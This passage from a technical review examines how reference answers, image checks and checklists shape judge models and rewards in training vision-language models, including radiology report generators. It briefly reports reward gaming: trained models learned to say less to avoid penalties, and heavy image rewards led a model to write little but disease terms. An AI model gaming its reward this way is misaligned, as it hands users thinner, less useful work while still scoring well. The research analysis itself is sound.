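A reference can also make a judge too strict. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) tested judges that looked for safety violations in answers about images. When GPT-4o was given a reference answer as well as the image, the share of violations it caught rose from 34% to 70%, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 45% to 30%. For every 100 real violations, false alarms rose from about 42 to 163. With the same references, the share a Gemini 3 judge caught rose from 32% to 48%, without such a sharp rise in false alarms.

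### Using the reference to decide what to check

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) gives the judge both sources but treats only the image as the truth. The judge first lists the differences between an answer and a reference, then checks each one against the image. It can decide that the answer is right, that the reference is right, that both are wrong or that both are acceptable. If every error counts equally, one version of the reward is

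$$\text{reward} = 1 - \frac{e}{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of differences and $e$ is the number on which the answer is wrong. If there are no differences, the answer gets a fixed neutral reward, because otherwise a short, vague answer could get full marks.

This could correct the reversed pair from the discussion of omissions, where GREEN scored draft 2 higher because draft 1 mentioned an enlarged heart that the radiologist's report had left out. A judge that checks differences would find two for draft 1, the missing atelectasis and the extra heart finding. If it reads the image correctly, it would count only the missing atelectasis as an error, so draft 1 would score 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Draft 2 differs from the report only in the missing atelectasis, so it would score 1 − 1/1 = 0.

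The paper tests the idea on photographs, using Gemini 3 Pro both to write the references and to judge. All the models in the table started from the same captioning model and were trained by reinforcement learning on the same 10,000 images, with only the reward differing. The second version of checked differences also gives an answer credit for the reference's errors. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure the accuracy and coverage of captions.

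| Reward | Average over nine skills | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.5 | 44.1 |
| Overall score from the image | 65.8 | 31.1 |
| Overall score from the image and a reference | 67.9 | 37.0 |
| Checked differences, answer's errors only | 69.3 | 45.6 |
| Checked differences, relative to the reference's errors | 71.5 | 49.8 |

This is a rare direct test of what a reference adds to an image judge in training. Training on the judge's overall scores made captions worse with or without a reference, because the model learned to avoid mistakes by saying less. Captions got worse by a smaller amount with the reference, but they improved on average only when the judge checked individual differences and gave credit for beating the reference. The experiment had no text-only judge, so it can't show whether the judge needed the image.

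A second test suggests that the reference helps by directing the judge's attention to errors it would otherwise miss, especially omissions. Gemini 3 Pro looked for errors in the same model's captions of 160 images, once with a human-written reference and once without. It found an average of 1.52 false claims and 0.80 omissions per caption with the reference, compared with 0.97 and 0.44 without it. Three experts checked about 300 of its verdicts and agreed with 87% of them, so most of the extra errors were probably real.

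### Having a stronger model write the reference

Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, built preference pairs about videos with captions in place of an expert's text. Their procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4V sees ten frames of a video and writes a detailed caption.
2. ChatGPT, which sees no frames, turns the caption into questions with expected answers.
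3. The model in training watches the video and writes six answers to each of 20,000 questions.
4. ChatGPT scores each answer from 1 to 5 using the caption and the expected answer. A random answer with a score of at least 3 becomes the chosen one, and a random answer with a lower score becomes the rejected one.

This gave about 17,000 pairs, and the scoring cost less than 20 dollars. To check the scores, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4V score pairs of answers about 490 videos directly from the frames. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47, and the judges preferred the same answer in just over 70% of pairs, excluding ties. This agreement is only moderate, and it doesn't show that either judge was right. GPT-4V also wrote the captions, so if it misread a frame, both judges could make the same mistake.

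DPO on these pairs raised the model's average accuracy on three existing sets of video questions from 62.7% to 70.8%. Those questions didn't come from GPT-4V's captions, so the model had learned more than patterns specific to those captions. When the expected answers were used as the chosen ones and the model's own as the rejected ones, accuracy on another test fell by about 3 points. Pairing references with a model's own answers also helped little in medicine.

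A caption error can spread through the whole procedure. If GPT-4V calls a blue car red, ChatGPT may ask what colour the car is, record "red" as the expected answer and reject every answer that says "blue". Zhang and colleagues' new test wouldn't reveal the problem, because its questions also come from GPT-4V's captions. The captions also miss events between the ten frames. For X-rays, a machine-written reference would avoid a radiologist's habitual omissions, but it would contain the caption model's errors.

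### Having the judge write its own reference

A judge could also answer the question itself and use its answer as the reference. In the text-only tests of *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, this raised the average accuracy of 11 judges from 72.3% to only 73.3%. References from GPT-4o raised it to only 74.0% with the same prompt, which didn't explain how to use a reference.

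A self-written answer can help a judge notice that a candidate contradicts the image, but it can also make the judge reject true details. In one example from Zou and colleagues, the judge marked down an answer for correctly describing where a "No Stop" sign was, because its own answer hadn't mentioned the sign's location.

The BIRCH method therefore builds the reference from the candidate answers. The judge compares both answers with the image, corrects or removes unsupported claims, and merges what is left into one text. If an answer mentions a Boeing 747 but the image doesn't show the exact model, the judge writes "a commercial airliner" instead. It then compares the original answers with the merged text. The table shows accuracy on the MLLM-as-a-Judge collection.

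| Judge | No extra text | Own caption | Own answer | BIRCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6% | 68.0% | 69.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 75.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.2% | 54.7% | 53.3% | 59.5% |

Llama gained the most, at 9.8 points. Its bias towards informative answers also fell the most, from 52.9 to 35.9. When the less informative answer was the better one, its accuracy rose from 29.3% to 50.7%, which is still no better than chance. Judging took about twice as long.

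BIRCH depends on the judge reading the image correctly. In one failure, the correct figure was 5,200 million, but one answer gave 5.2 million. The judge copied the wrong figure into the merged text, which supported the wrong answer. In another case, the merged text was reliable, but the judge still preferred the more informative answer. Weaker judges also write worse references. GPT-5 gave Gemini 2.5 Flash's merged texts an average quality score of 4.4 and LLaVA-1.5-13B's 3.7, compared with 3.1 and 3.2 for the original answers.

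For X-ray reports, BIRCH should detect some omissions that a claim-checking judge misses. If one draft reports only an enlarged heart and the other also reports effusions, the merged text will include the effusions, and the shorter draft will look incomplete. If the judge writes a description before listing the answers' claims, as in *MJ1*, the description may lack the detail needed to check them. Zou and colleagues tested only BIRCH's verdicts, so its value for building training pairs is unknown.

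### Adding an image score to a report score

A developer can also combine a score calculated from the report with one calculated from the image. Many mixed rewards for X-ray reports use only the written report. UniRG, for example, from *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), combines measures of wording and extracted medical content with a language model's count of clinical errors. In the paper's tests, this mix produced a better RadCliQ score than any single measure. Without the error count in the reward, errors per report didn't steadily fall during training.

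Four radiologists looking at the current and earlier X-rays rated UniRG's reports above those of GPT-5, MedGemma and MedVersa, and marked fewer false findings and omissions in them. So a model can do well when radiologists grade its reports against the image, even if its reward came only from reports. But the four systems differ in much more than their rewards, and this comparison can't show what an image score would have added.

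VALOR, from Bose, Rajendran and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation*, does include one. It first trains the model with rewards for similarity to the radiologist's report. In the second stage, a separate medical model, which stays unchanged, turns the X-ray and each draft into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. The drafts are then in competition: the most similar one gets an image score $v$ of 1, the least similar gets 0, and the others are evenly spaced between. The combined reward is

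$$R = (1-\lambda)\,t + \lambda\,v$$

where $t$ is the score from the report and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the image. The table shows the effect of changing only this weight. F1 measures agreement with the reports on 14 findings.

| Weight of the image score | F1, IU-Xray | F1, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.8 | 61.9 |
| 0.5 | 57.2 | 63.7 |
| 1 | Training failed | Training failed |

The image score added 1.4 and 1.8 points. This test may understate its value, since F1 gives no credit for a true finding that the radiologist left out. But the figures for a weight of 0 are the same as those for VALOR without its visual stage, so the versions may not have trained for equally long. Bose and colleagues also report that large image weights made the model write little except disease terms. Naming a disease may be enough for a text to score as similar to an X-ray, even if the text is a poor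 report.

Even with a weight of 0.5, the image score can have more influence than the report score. With four drafts, neighbouring image scores differ by 1/3, while report scores may differ by only a few hundredths. If $t$ is 0.60 for one draft and 0.65 for another, and their image scores are 1 and 2/3, the first draft wins by 0.80 to 0.66. The image score would determine this ranking even if the underlying similarity scores were almost equal.

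Other methods tie the image score to a particular region. *UR²-MLLM* (2026) compares a statement with the part of the X-ray that the model points to, then subtracts the average similarity for random areas of the same size, so a statement that fits any chest X-ray scores low. In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model received one reward for finding the right region and another for describing it correctly. Removing the first reward gave the worst results on most measures, while removing the second did little harm. This supports rewarding location, but the method requires the correct regions, which are another kind of reference.

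Combined scores can also conflict. In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, adding a reward for wording from the start lowered clinical F1 from 0.514 to 0.510. Training for clinical accuracy first and adding the wording reward later gave an F1 of 0.516 and better wording.

### Turning the reference into a checklist

A rubric is a list of criteria that a judge marks one by one. Developers can write a rubric from a reference, so a report of a tube, an effusion and atelectasis becomes three items. In the earlier example, both drafts mention the tube and the effusion, so each meets two of the three. The drafts tie instead of forming a reversed pair, and the developer can drop them.

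The drawback is that an invented rib fracture would also go unpenalized, because no item on the list covers it. An image judge could check the claims outside the list. *CCCaption* (2026) uses a similar division for photographs, with one reward for completeness and another for correctness. To judge correctness, it splits a caption into short factual statements that a judge can check. On a test of made-up content, its model did 0.38 points better than its starting model, while CapRL, which has no correctness reward, did 0.86 points worse than its starting model. The two started from different models, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference.

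Rubrics can also score how well an answer is grounded in the image, as in RuCL, a method described in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). The survey also describes ContextRL, which gives the reward model a full reference solution. A checklist should reduce the influence of style, but it will omit any finding that the radiologist left out.

### What still gets through

The table shows what would happen to a draft that correctly reports a finding. "Misread" means the image model marks the finding as absent.

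| Design | Report omits it, image model sees it | Report mentions it, image model misreads it | Report omits it, image model misreads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image judge with the report as extra text | May accept it | May trust the report | Probably rejects it |
| Checking differences against the image | Accepts it | Never checks it, since draft and report agree | Rejects it |
| Machine-written caption or BIRCH, no report | Accepts it | Rejects it | Rejects it |
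| Report score plus image score | Scores conflict | Scores conflict | Both scores fall |
| Checklist from the report | Ignores it | Accepts it | Ignores it |

Checking differences looks best here, but it is risky to let the judge use the image to accept findings that the report doesn't mention. In the counts by Kobayashi and colleagues, only about 7% of the X-rays whose reports didn't mention an enlarged heart showed one. Suppose the model in training and the judge are each 85% accurate. The model's draft reports an enlarged heart on one of these X-rays, and the judge agrees. If the two models' errors are independent, the claim is true 71% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the judge's agreement adds no information, and the claim is true only 30% of the time. For effusions, which were present on about 20% of the X-rays whose reports didn't mention them, the claim is true 89%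 of the time with independent errors and 58% with identical ones. A judge that differs from the model in training is therefore much more useful than a copy of it.

Reports omitted about 44% of enlarged hearts. If the judge's errors were independent of those omissions, a judge with 85% sensitivity would miss 15% of the omitted cases, so both sources would miss under 7% of all enlarged hearts. The real share is probably higher, because a mildly enlarged heart is both easier to leave out of a report and harder for a model to see. When both sources miss a finding, the judge usually rejects a draft that mentions it in favor of one that omits it and looks complete. Correcting this requires outside information, such as a fresh reading by a radiologist or the estimate of a finding's true frequency that PU-DPO uses, rather than more verdicts from the same two sources.
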